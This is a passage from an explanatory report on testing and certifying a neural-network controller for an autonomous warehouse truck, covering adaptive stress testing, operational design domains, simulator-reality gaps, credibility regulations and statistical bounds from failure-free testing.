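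Chandra Shekar and colleagues propose a search for the border between passing and failing conditions. It first tests the corners of the parameter space; the truck's six parameters give 2⁶ = 64. If the truck passes at 0.4 m/s and fails at 2 m/s with everything else equal, the next test is halfway, at 1.2 m/s. The search then tests the middle of the space and follows the border from there. Designers can use the border to decide how far to narrow the ODD, but in many dimensions it can contain many scenarios. In one example from Régnier and colleagues, almost a third of all scenarios lay on it. They count diagonal neighbours, so a point inside a six-dimensional grid has 728 neighbours.

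Simulations can be slow, so some methods predict which ones are worth running. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model of the environment on the controller's training log and uses it to estimate whether a proposed test will end in failure. The simulator then runs only the tests that seem most likely to do so. Such a model saves time, but it has little basis for predicting outcomes in conditions the training never included.

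### Adaptive stress testing

A person in the warehouse can change direction at any moment. If the simulated person can make one of five movements every tenth of a second, a ten-second scenario has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, possible sequences. Most of the dangerous ones are implausible, with the person darting back and forth in front of the truck. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure.

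It uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the environment instead of the truck. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop. At each step, the learner chooses what the environment does, such as how the person moves or how large the sensor error is. The simulator carries this out, lets the system under test respond, and returns the probability of the chosen disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The learner's reward has three parts:

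- Each ordinary step earns log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance. The value is zero for a certain event and strongly negative for an improbable one.
- Reaching a failure ends the run without a penalty.
- Running out of time without a failure incurs a large penalty.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path to failure with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose that at each step, continuing to walk has a probability of 0.9 and suddenly turning back has a probability of 0.01. Ten steps of continuing to walk total −1.05, while nine such steps and one sudden turn total −5.55. If both paths lead to a violation, the learner receives a higher reward for the first. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that the final penalty can be the distance by which the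 run missed a failure, which guides the learner even before it has found one.

Testers also have to define failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) allows the definition to include near misses as well as collisions. For the truck, violations are the better target, because a learner that looks for collisions may find cases where a person steps out half a metre ahead and no controller could stop. If the truck brakes fully in such a case, it commits no violation, so a search for violations would not flag the case.

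The best-known application is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), researchers tested a prototype in simulated encounters and found several categories of near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation at the same time. The researchers reported these failures to the development team and also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS. Their results became part of the certification case. The comparison was useful because failures in a new system do not by themselves show that it is worse than the old one.

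Simulators often combine models from several suppliers, who may keep the internal workings secret. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt AST to this problem. Their learner steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system, and uses past observations to compensate for the state it cannot observe. The reward discourages abrupt turns so that the ships it steers behave plausibly. The trained learner remained effective after the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

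### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not provide a failure probability, because its tests are not a sample of real use. Each test depends on earlier results, and the search concentrates on scenarios that looked likely to produce a violation. Ten thousand unsuccessful attempts may all fall within one small part of the ODD. Importance sampling can estimate a failure probability from deliberately dangerous tests, but only if testers know how much more often they ran each scenario than it occurs in service.

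The result also depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that explores a branching tree of choices, and did so more efficiently. Results can also vary between runs of the same tool. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an annual competition that scores falsification tools by how many of ten runs find a violation and how many simulations they need, on benchmarks that include neural network controllers. A tool that succeeds in six of the ten runs misses an existing violation in the other four.

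Testers can check how well their search finds defects by planting some, for example by making the network ignore anyone beyond 2 m. If the search misses a planted defect, it is inadequate. Finding them all justifies more trust in the search, but the real defects may be harder to find than the planted ones.

The total failure probability can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If AST finds a failure path with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per encounter, there may be a million other paths at 10⁻¹² each that together add 10⁻⁶ to the total.

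### Conditions that nobody listed

Every method so far explores only parameters that someone wrote down. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating domain includes walls and doors but not their material. A laser scanner may not detect a translucent door, and no test would reveal this if all the simulated doors were opaque. Similarly, "people" may be too broad a category for a shuttle bus that must treat children and adults differently.

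Adding a seventh parameter at five levels, such as the person's height, multiplies the truck's full grid by five, to 78,125 tests. Hawkins and colleagues recommend repeatedly refining the domain and its scenarios, using reviewers from different backgrounds and data from systems in operation. Physical trials also help, because a real warehouse contains reflective film, hanging straps and crouching people even if nobody listed them.

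### Parameters that depend on each other

Testers usually write an ODD as a list of separate ranges, but some combinations of values within those ranges cannot occur. For example, if conventional software limits the truck to 1.2 m/s when it carries more than 750 kg, a test with 1,000 kg at 2 m/s is impossible. Each of the 25 tests covers 15 pairs of values. If testers delete the impossible test, they have to add new tests to cover its other 14 pairs, which appear in no other test.

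Ignoring dependence between conditions also distorts random sampling. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters take place on a wet floor and 10 per cent involve a dark coat. If the two conditions are sampled separately, they coincide in 0.2 per cent of tests. But if the wet floor is near the loading door, where 60 per cent of people wear dark coats, they coincide in 1.2 per cent of real encounters, six times as many.

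One remedy is to derive the ODD from recorded operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump around each recorded condition, with height 1 at the recording itself and falling towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, they combine the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

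If the bumps around two nearby recordings have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a condition, the condition's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using held-out recordings. If they know that some conditions lie outside the ODD, they narrow the closest bumps until those conditions score below the threshold. The resulting region can have holes and curved edges, so it reflects dependences between variables that are lost when each variable has a separate range.

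They tested the method on two simplified versions of ACAS X, one for vertical and one for horizontal avoidance, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. Over 99 per cent of the states it accepted belonged to the known ODD, but it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test states in the vertical version and 46 per cent in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. In another test, the researchers withheld a region of the vertical data. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the states in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once it had examples of states to exclude.

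Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes recorded conditions even if they are dangerous and excludes unrecorded ones even if they are harmless. The truck's logs would also omit anything its sensors did not detect, so a person in dark clothing whom the scanner missed would be absent from the ODD. The method is better suited to finding combinations that the experts overlooked than to replacing their list.

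### At and beyond the boundary

The truck will sometimes leave its ODD, for instance when oil makes the floor more slippery than the damp concrete its makers assumed. Testers should therefore include values just inside and just outside each limit, such as floors that allow braking at 0.85 and 0.75 m/s², and runs in which the truck crosses a limit while moving.

Hawkins and colleagues list ways that recognising the boundary can go wrong. The system may report a crossing that has not happened, miss a real one, or keep its last answer for too long or too short a time. If the truck takes one second to detect the oil, it travels 2 m at top speed in that time. The researchers add that tests only sample the boundary, so a complicated boundary may also need analysis.

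The SRS then has to specify what the truck does outside the ODD. The truck has to slow down and stop by itself, because handing control to a person, a common solution for cars, would be too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer stably again, and the truck would cover 70 m in that time. On an icy ramp, the truck may still fail to stop if the brakes cannot hold it.

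The checker can still calculate F(x) there from the true grip. With braking of only 0.5 m/s², the truck needs 5.2 m of clear floor to hold 2 m/s. Testers should record such violations separately, since the test criterion in the SRS covers only runs within the ODD. They should also check whether the truck recognised the boundary and followed its stopping strategy.

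## Showing that the simulator is accurate enough

The checker relies on values from the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the checker passes commands that the SRS forbids in the warehouse. A run of simulations without violations therefore needs separate evidence about the simulator gap, the difference between simulated and real behavior under the same conditions.

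### Accuracy for a purpose

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. A simulator can therefore have high fidelity for one purpose and low fidelity for another. The truck's simulator has to reproduce whatever determines whether a command is forbidden. An error matters if it changes the limit on the command or the command the network gives.

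The truck's rule shows how much each error matters. The truck needs a gap of 2.53 m to hold 2 m/s on a dry floor.

| Difference between simulator and reality | Error in the gap |
|---|---|
| The independent stop takes 0.6 s to act, and the simulator assumes 0.5 s | 0.20 m |
| The scan is 0.1 s older than in the simulator | 0.20 m |
| The real brakes are 10 per cent weaker | 0.15 m |
| The scanner reads 5 cm too long | 0.05 m |
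| The shelves are the wrong colour | None |

Leaving out a delay of a tenth of a second matters more than getting the braking force wrong by 10%. The colour of the shelves is irrelevant because the network receives distances, not pictures. Shiny film around a pallet may matter, because it can deflect the scanner's beam.

### Six places to look for a gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, on the gap between simulation and reality in tests of automated vehicles. They divide a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated.

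| Component | Possible gap for the truck |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The simulated floor is evenly damp, and the real one has puddles |
| Actors | Simulated people walk steadily, and real ones stop to read labels |
| Perception | A real dark coat returns less light than the simulated one |
| Localization (the vehicle's estimate of its own position and state) | The real wheel sensor reads zero when the wheels lock |
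| Actuation | The real brakes need time to build up force |
| Control computer and software | The real computer sends some commands late |

A gap in any of these can mislead testers. It can make the simulator easier for the controller than reality, which hides real failures and creates false confidence, or harder, which produces false alarms and leads engineers to spend time correcting faults that exist only in the simulator.

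The survey cites experiments in which failures found in simulation sometimes only partly recurred on the physical vehicle, and different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests also differed in which inputs caused failures. Some simulators give different results when testers repeat the same run. The survey treats this inconsistency as separate from the gap between simulation and reality, but it makes that gap harder to measure.

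Research has concentrated on the realism of scenarios, road users and sensor data. About three quarters of the 235 studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 94 per cent report some way of measuring it or validating the remedy. Only 61 combine different kinds of measures, such as those for sensor data and vehicle motion, and even those do not establish which differences change a test verdict. A supplier can therefore learn little from a simulator's lifelike images about whether it models braking correctly.

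### Four attributes of a test toolchain

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 calls for evidence of four attributes before anyone uses virtual tests to validate or approve an AI system. These attributes apply to the whole toolchain, including the truck model, the scanner model, the software that runs them and the checker.

*Fit for purpose* means that the tools suit the question. The supplier states the test objective and the boundaries of the ODD, then derives what each model has to reproduce. If the ODD excludes night driving, the supplier doesn't need to validate the sensor models in low light. The truck's ODD excludes ramps, so its braking model doesn't have to cover slopes, but it must cover damp concrete and a full load.

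*Capability* concerns which faults the tests can reveal. The supplier lists the toolchain's assumptions and limitations, chooses measures of fidelity, and justifies a tolerance for each. For the truck, one measure could be the stopping distance, with a tolerance of 10 cm. The supplier could justify that tolerance by showing that the rule includes a safety margin of at least 10 cm.

*Correctness* means that the software's results match its equations. Suppose that in each 0.1 s step, the simulator first reduces the truck's speed and then moves the truck at the new speed. Under full braking from 2 m/s, the simulated truck stops in 0.9 m, although the equations give 1 m. With steps of 0.05 s, it stops in 0.95 m. Testers can find this error without a real truck by halving the step and checking whether the stopping distance changes. TR 5469 also calls for sensitivity analysis, which varies the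 inputs to see which ones affect the result most.

*Accuracy* is agreement with measurements of the real system. TR 5469 suggests validating the separate models first, then the vehicle and the sensors each within the simulated environment, and finally the integrated system. Testing the parts separately may reveal errors that cancel out in the complete simulation. For example, if the simulated scanner overestimates distances and the simulated brakes are too strong, the simulated truck brakes too late but stops too quickly. These errors can cancel out at one speed, so that the truck stops in the right place, but they will not cancel out at another.

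No standard toolchain exists for this work. The developer explains the design, and the assessor reviews it during certification. The assessor also considers how an error in the tool could affect the finished product. The truck's checker deserves particular attention because a wrong sign in its formula could turn every violation into a pass.

### Credibility rules for automated road vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies similar ideas to the approval of fully automated road vehicles. As Régnier and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer must assess the credibility of its simulations, and the approval authority examines that assessment. The assessment covers the same four attributes as well as usability, meaning the training and experience that users of the tools need. The approval tests may not rely on simulation alone, and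 the authority must carry out or witness a set of physical tests.

These credibility provisions are still current. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, but in the annex on assessment it changed only a figure about turning distances and a clause on manufacturers' arrangements with other organisations. It also added requirements for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, which is the closest case to the truck. Its collision tests place the smallest road user the system can detect at up to eight positions, such as behind a curve and just past the end of a ramp.

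On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment to a parallel global regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

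Neither set of rules covers warehouse trucks. A supplier can borrow their structure but cannot simply copy a number for the acceptable gap. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN regulations.

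### Choosing scenarios for paired tests

In a paired test, testers run the same scenario physically and in simulation, then compare the outcomes. For the truck, a motorised dummy can move into the aisle in place of a person. Physical tests are slow, so the choice of scenarios matters.

The most informative tests are close to the limit. With a person 6 m ahead on a dry floor, holding 2 m/s is permitted even if the simulator is off by 20 cm, but at 2.6 m an error of that size changes whether it is permitted. Testers also need to cover the corners of the ODD, such as a full load on the dampest floor, because a braking model that fits an empty truck on dry concrete may be wrong there.

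Repeating only the simulated failures on the real truck can expose false alarms, but it cannot reveal real failures that the simulator missed. Some pairs should therefore come from scenarios that the network narrowly passed in simulation. Others should be drawn at random from the operating profile, which may include conditions that the testers would not have chosen.

Testers should also keep the data they use to adjust the simulator separate from the data they use to judge it. If they tune the simulated brakes until 20 stops match, matching those stops is not evidence that the simulator is accurate. They need new stops, preferably at other speeds and loads. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly distinguish real-world information used to build a simulation from real-world evidence used to evaluate it.

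### Running a pair and comparing the results

The simulation has to start from the conditions the testers measured, not the ones they planned. If the planned speed is 2 m/s but the truck is doing 1.93 m/s, its braking distance at 1.5 m/s² is 9 cm shorter than planned. Unless the simulation uses the measured speed, this difference would look like a simulator error. The test instruments also need to be more accurate than the truck's own sensors, because a real test doesn't supply exact distances as a simulator does.

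A complete run shows that the two trucks behaved differently, but not why. Testers can isolate the cause by replaying parts of the physical recording:

1. Give the recorded sensor readings to the network in the simulator. It should produce the recorded commands, so any mismatch points to the software or its timing.
2. Give the recorded commands to the simulated truck. A difference in speed or position points to the braking and motor models.
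3. Place the simulated truck at the recorded positions and compare the scans. A difference points to the scanner model.
4. Run the complete loop and compare the path, the commands, the smallest margin to the limit and the verdict.

Small differences in the first three comparisons can grow in the fourth, which is closed-loop. Two paths may also differ visibly while every command stays well inside the permitted set. The smallest margin is the most useful single measure here because it can be calculated even for runs without a violation.

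Real stops vary, so testers should repeat each physical scenario several times and run the simulation with different random sensor errors. If they compare only one physical stop with one simulated stop, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from an inaccurate simulator or an unusual stop.

### How averages hide disagreement

Suppose the simulated truck stops 5 cm later than the real one on dry floors and 20 cm earlier on wet ones. With four dry tests for every wet one, the average error is zero, but the simulator underestimates the stopping distance on wet floors, where the truck needs the most room.

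Verdicts can average out in the same way. Here are invented results from 200 paired tests:

| | Violation in simulation | No violation in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation on the real truck | 6 | 4 |
| No violation on the real truck | 4 | 186 |

The violation rate is 5 per cent in both the simulated and the real runs, and the verdicts agree in 96 per cent of pairs. Yet the simulator missed four of the ten real violations. If only 20 pairs came within 20 cm of the limit and all eight disagreements were among them, agreement near the limit is 60 per cent. Testers should report agreement separately for each range of margins and each floor.

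Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, whereas a hazard that the simulator misses can be catastrophic. A supplier could therefore accept a moderate number of false alarms but set a very low limit for missed violations.

### Seventeen near misses in 500

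Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for the difference between real and simulated failure rates. Let r be the rate that testers estimate from real scenarios and s the rate from simulated ones. The simulator passes if

Pr(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α the required confidence.

Their worked example uses invented numbers for an automated car and counts near misses as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, so r is 3.4 per cent. It has 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, so s is 2.25 per cent. The tolerance is 2 percentage points, and the required confidence is 95 per cent.

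The observed difference of 1.15 points is within the 2-point tolerance, but both estimates are uncertain. The variance of a rate p estimated from n scenarios is about p(1 − p)/n. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.88 points for the difference. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the true difference is within the tolerance is 0.83, which is too low for the simulator to pass.

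The testers in the example then run 4,000 simulated scenarios and count 102 near misses. The probability rises to 0.91, which is still too low. They improve the simulator and find 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs, which raises the probability to slightly more than 0.95, enough to pass. They then run 50,000 scenarios and get a simulated rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.69 to 2.98 per cent.

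That last interval describes the simulated car. The 3.4 per cent measured on the road lies outside it, which is possible because the test allowed a difference of 2 percentage points. A large simulation can therefore produce a narrow interval even when we know much less precisely how the real system behaves.

### Sampling error and modelling error

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between the simulation and road-test estimates into three parts: the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the road tests, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true simulated rate and the true real rate. More simulation runs reduce the first part, and more road tests reduce the second. Only a better simulator can reduce the bias.

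In the example, if the simulated near-miss rate stays at 2.25 per cent, doubling the simulations to 4,000 raises the probability only from 0.83 to 0.84, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.85. The increase to 0.91 in the published example comes mostly from the higher near-miss rate in the second batch.

Suppose the truck's simulator assumes that a damp floor allows braking at 1 m/s², when the real limit is 0.8 m/s². A million runs would give a very precise violation rate, but for a floor with more grip than the one in the warehouse.

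The researchers are cautious about treating a pass as evidence that the simulator is accurate. When failures are rare, a small real sample usually contains none, so even an inaccurate simulator will match it if it also produces none. At the guarded truck's limit of one violation per 100,000 encounters, the expected number of violations in 500 physical encounters is 0.005. Comparing the smallest margins in each pair of physical and simulated encounters would give far more information about the simulator's accuracy than comparing two counts of zero.

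A tolerance of 2 percentage points would also be useless at such a low rate. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in safety cases. They conclude that a formal treatment of simulator accuracy is desirable and probably feasible, but that passing their test does not prove that a simulator is faithful. Proving this would require combining the statistics with evidence about the physical models and the quality of the software, and they leave the method to future work.

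### Simulation-gap functions

A single figure for the gap cannot show where the simulator is inaccurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead calculates a bound that can vary with the state and the command. Despite its title, the paper bounds the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, not between a simulator and reality.

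Let f(x, u) be the next state that the simple model predicts from state x under command u. The simulator includes random effects, so its next state varies between runs, with an average of F̄(x, u). For each quantity i in the state, such as position or heading, the researchers look for a function γ with

|F̄ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

They construct it in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a small distance of one of them.
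2. From each sample state, apply every available command for one time step, once in the simple model and 1,000 times in the simulator.
3. Fit a function that lies above all the differences between the model and the simulator's average.
4. Raise the function to allow for states between the samples and for random error in the averages.

The last step assumes that the random variation has a limited variance and that a small change in the state does not cause a jump in the next state. The second assumption would fail for the truck at the edge of a puddle. Designers then treat γ as a disturbance that the controller must withstand.

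The researchers tried this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With a controller from their earlier method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. With the new controller, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours. In a second experiment, a pendulum stayed within its limits on average under the new method but not under the old one.

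The formal guarantee, which the researchers say holds with 95.95 per cent confidence for the robot, covers only the average path. An average path can avoid every obstacle while some individual runs hit one, so the theorem does not guarantee the collision-free runs seen in the experiment. The bound is also loose. For position, it is about 11 times the farthest the robot can move in one step. The proof bounds the chance of error at one state and command, then applies that bound to all states and commands together without adding up the chances, so the true confidence may be lower than 95.95 per cent.

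Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. A supplier could still use the idea with paired tests. Suppose measurements show that in each 0.1-second control cycle, the real truck loses up to 0.01 m/s less speed than the simulated one, which equals 0.1 m/s² less braking. If deceleration falls from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s², the braking distance from 2 m/s rises from 1.33 m to 1.43 m, so the checker must allow an extra 10 cm.

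### Deliberately pessimistic simulators

Testers can make the simulator harsher than reality instead of trying to match it exactly. If the network commits no violations with weaker brakes, longer delays and worse scans than the real truck has, small errors in the simulator matter less.

Paired tests indicate how much harsher the simulator should be. Suppose testers trigger the independent stop from 2 m/s on a dry floor in 36 paired tests. On average, the real truck needs 3 cm more to stop than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 6 cm and a standard error of 1 cm. Correcting the simulator by 3 cm would not be enough, because individual stops vary. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about one real stop in 44 is more than 15 cm longer than the uncorrected simulation predicts.

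An allowance with a one-in-ten-million chance of being exceeded would be 5.2 standard deviations above the average, or 34 cm. Lowering the simulated braking from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s² lengthens the stop by about that much and raises the gap needed to hold 2 m/s from 2.53 to 2.87 m. However, 36 tests provide almost no information about such rare stops, so the 34 cm depends on the assumed distribution and on an explanation of why the stops vary.

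Pessimistic simulator settings help only if the testers know which direction is dangerous, and that can differ between hazards. Weak brakes are pessimistic for a person ahead but optimistic for a loose load, because a simulated truck that cannot brake harder than 1.2 m/s² will never throw off a pallet that slides at 1.5 m/s². Similarly, a simulated scanner that reads every distance 20 cm too short can hide late braking, because it makes the network brake earlier than it would with correct readings.

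Too much pessimism also makes the tests less informative. If the simulated floor is so slippery that no command is permitted in most encounters, the tests show little about how the network chooses between permitted commands. Testers can reduce these problems by also running the scenarios with realistic settings and with a separate pessimistic version for each hazard.

They can also check directly that the simulator is pessimistic. In every pair, the smallest margin in the simulation should be no larger than the one on the real truck, and a single clear exception means that the simulator overstates the margin somewhere. Zhao and colleagues hope to turn this one-sided comparison into a probability, for example 95 per cent, that the real failure rate is no worse than the simulated one. The final probability claim could then use the simulated rate as an upper limit, while also accounting for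 the remaining 5 per cent of doubt.

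## What a number of tests without violations proves

Suppose the truck's network completes n simulated encounters without a violation. If the encounters are independent and each has the same probability p of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. Testers can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5 per cent:

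(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean encounters, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, since a network with a higher p would pass fewer than 5 in 100 such series of tests. The limit on p is 3 divided by the number of encounters for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 divided by that number for 99 per cent.

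### Tests needed for each level

The table shows how much failure-free testing brings the bound down to the upper limit of each SIL at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Failure limit per demand | Demands without failure | Failure limit per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
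| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures in rounded form. A shutdown function that acts less than once a year could pass 299 physical tests in a few weeks. The truck's limit is set per hour, so it needs three million hours of testing without a violation, or 30 million encounters at ten an hour. If a guard stops 99 per cent of violations, the network's own limit is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 300,000 encounters are enough.

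The figures per demand need some care because the standard's average probability of failure on demand is mainly a hardware measure. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* relates it to how long equipment is unavailable, which depends on fault detection, proof tests and repairs. A valve becomes more likely to fail the longer it goes without a test. The test bound assumes the same failure probability for every demand, which suits a fixed network better than a valve.

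A controller can also meet the limit with a violation in its tests. With one violation in n encounters, the bound is 4.74/n, so one violation in 47.4 million encounters supports a claim of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. The controller would still fail the truck's SRS, because the SRS test criterion allows no violation in any run.

Meeting that criterion does not prove that the network never gives a forbidden command. The bound 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Testing alone could rule out violations only by covering every possible input, and the truck's distance readings have about 10⁴⁰ combinations.

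Running enough simulated encounters is no longer the main obstacle. At 20 seconds each, 30 million encounters would take one computer 19 years in real time. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish in 17 hours. A supplier can buy that much computing, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated truck.

### From the simulated truck to the real one

To carry the claim over to the warehouse, imagine that every real encounter also has a simulated copy. A real violation then falls into one of two groups: either the copy contains a violation too, or it does not. The probability of the first group cannot exceed the simulated violation rate. Call the probability of the second group the miss rate. This gives

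real violation rate ≤ simulated violation rate + miss rate

Simulations reduce only the uncertainty in the simulated rate. The miss rate has to come from paired tests. If testers draw 300 pairs at random from the operating profile and find no miss, the same formula bounds the miss rate at 3/300, or 1 per cent. With 30 million clean simulations, the sum is

0.0000001 + 0.01 = 0.0100001

Running a thousand times as many simulations would change only the last digits of the result. At ten encounters an hour, a violation rate of 1 per cent per encounter means one violation every ten hours, which is 100,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

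Confidence in the combined claim is also slightly below 95 per cent, because either bound could be wrong. To keep 95 per cent overall, testers can calculate each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, which replaces 3 with 3.7 and raises the bound on the miss rate to 1.2 per cent.

Adding pairs does not solve the problem, because bringing the miss rate down to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million pairs, and each includes a physical test. If none of those physical tests contained a violation, they would prove the claim without any simulation.

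### Evidence that can tighten the miss rate

Counting misses ignores most of what a paired test measures. Testers can instead use the size of the differences, as in the 34 cm allowance for longer stops, if a known physical limit, such as a minimum brake pressure, prevents differences much larger than those measured.

They can also choose pairs where misses are possible. Suppose engineers can show that the simulated gap is never wrong by more than 20 cm. The simulator can then miss a violation only in encounters where the simulated truck comes within 20 cm of the limit. If that happens in one encounter in 1,000, and 300 pairs from this group contain no miss, the miss rate is at most

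0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per encounter

That is roughly what the guarded truck needs, and it takes the same number of physical tests. The weak point is the claim that errors never exceed 20 cm. If the scanner fails to detect a person in dark clothing, the error is metres, and the pairs near the limit would not show it. The supplier would need separate evidence for such cases, for example from a test bench where the scanner takes thousands of readings of different fabrics in an hour.

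Real operation also provides physical tests. A fleet of 100 trucks meets about five million people a year, so a year without a violation bounds the real rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁷ takes six years without a violation. The supplier can use this evidence only if the trucks record every violation, including those involving people the scanner missed. The evidence also comes too late to justify putting the first truck into service, unless a guard can protect people without relying on the network.

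### Independent tests

Ladkin and Littlewood report that, according to assessors, many developers simply put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. They argue that this generally fails because the conditions the formula requires do not hold.

One condition for this bound is that the tests are independent. Suppose testers create 300,000 different encounters and run each 100 times with random sensor noise. If the network's errors depend on the layout of the encounter and hardly at all on the noise, 100 runs of the same encounter give almost the same information as one. The true bound is then 3/300,000, or 10⁻⁵ per encounter, which is a hundred times weaker than the 10⁻⁷ the testers would get by counting all 30 million runs as independent.

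Counting commands as tests is an even larger mistake, because successive commands respond to nearly the same situation. At the truck's rate of 36,000 commands an hour, 30 million commands take only 833 hours and cover about 8,300 encounters. If each encounter counts as one test, the bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Memory can also link one test to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a function that stores recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise. Its response depends on earlier readings, but the formula can still apply if engineers treat the whole sequence as one input. For software that returns to a defined starting state, the sequence runs from one reset to the next. The truck's network has no memory, so one test can be a single encounter, from when the person appears until the path is clear.

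However, the truck's condition does carry over from one encounter to the next, as dust collects on the scanner and the brakes warm up during a shift. If each simulated encounter starts with a clean lens and cool brakes, the simulations never include the end of a long shift, when violations may be most common. Testers should draw the starting condition at random too, or simulate complete shifts and count each shift as one test.

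### The right operating profile

The bound holds for the mix of encounters in the tests. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall failure probability by multiplying the failure probability for each kind of scenario by that kind's share of real use, then adding the results. If the shares change, so does the total, even though the controller stays the same.

Suppose 2 per cent of the 30 million clean encounters took place on a wet floor, but 10 per cent of encounters in the warehouse do. In the worst case, violations occur only on wet floors, so the bound rises fivefold to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. If no condition is more than k times as common in the warehouse as in the tests, the bound rises by at most a factor of k.

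Testers can use this rule to allow for an uncertain profile. If they expect between 2 and 10 per cent of encounters to be on wet floors, they can test with 10 per cent. If the real share is 2 per cent, dry floors are 98/90 times as common as in the tests, so the bound rises by at most 9 per cent anywhere in the range.

The rule does not cover conditions that the tests leave out. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves reflective film and no simulated one does, the network might err every time the film is present. The bound therefore stays above 10⁻⁴ per encounter, a thousand times the target, however many other encounters the testers run.

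Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test record, not just a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it routinely fails to perform its critical function. Records of normal operation would not contain that combination, so a new user whose equipment occasionally produces it would see failures that the record gave no reason to expect.

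Unlisted conditions can matter even when developers have tried to exclude them. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

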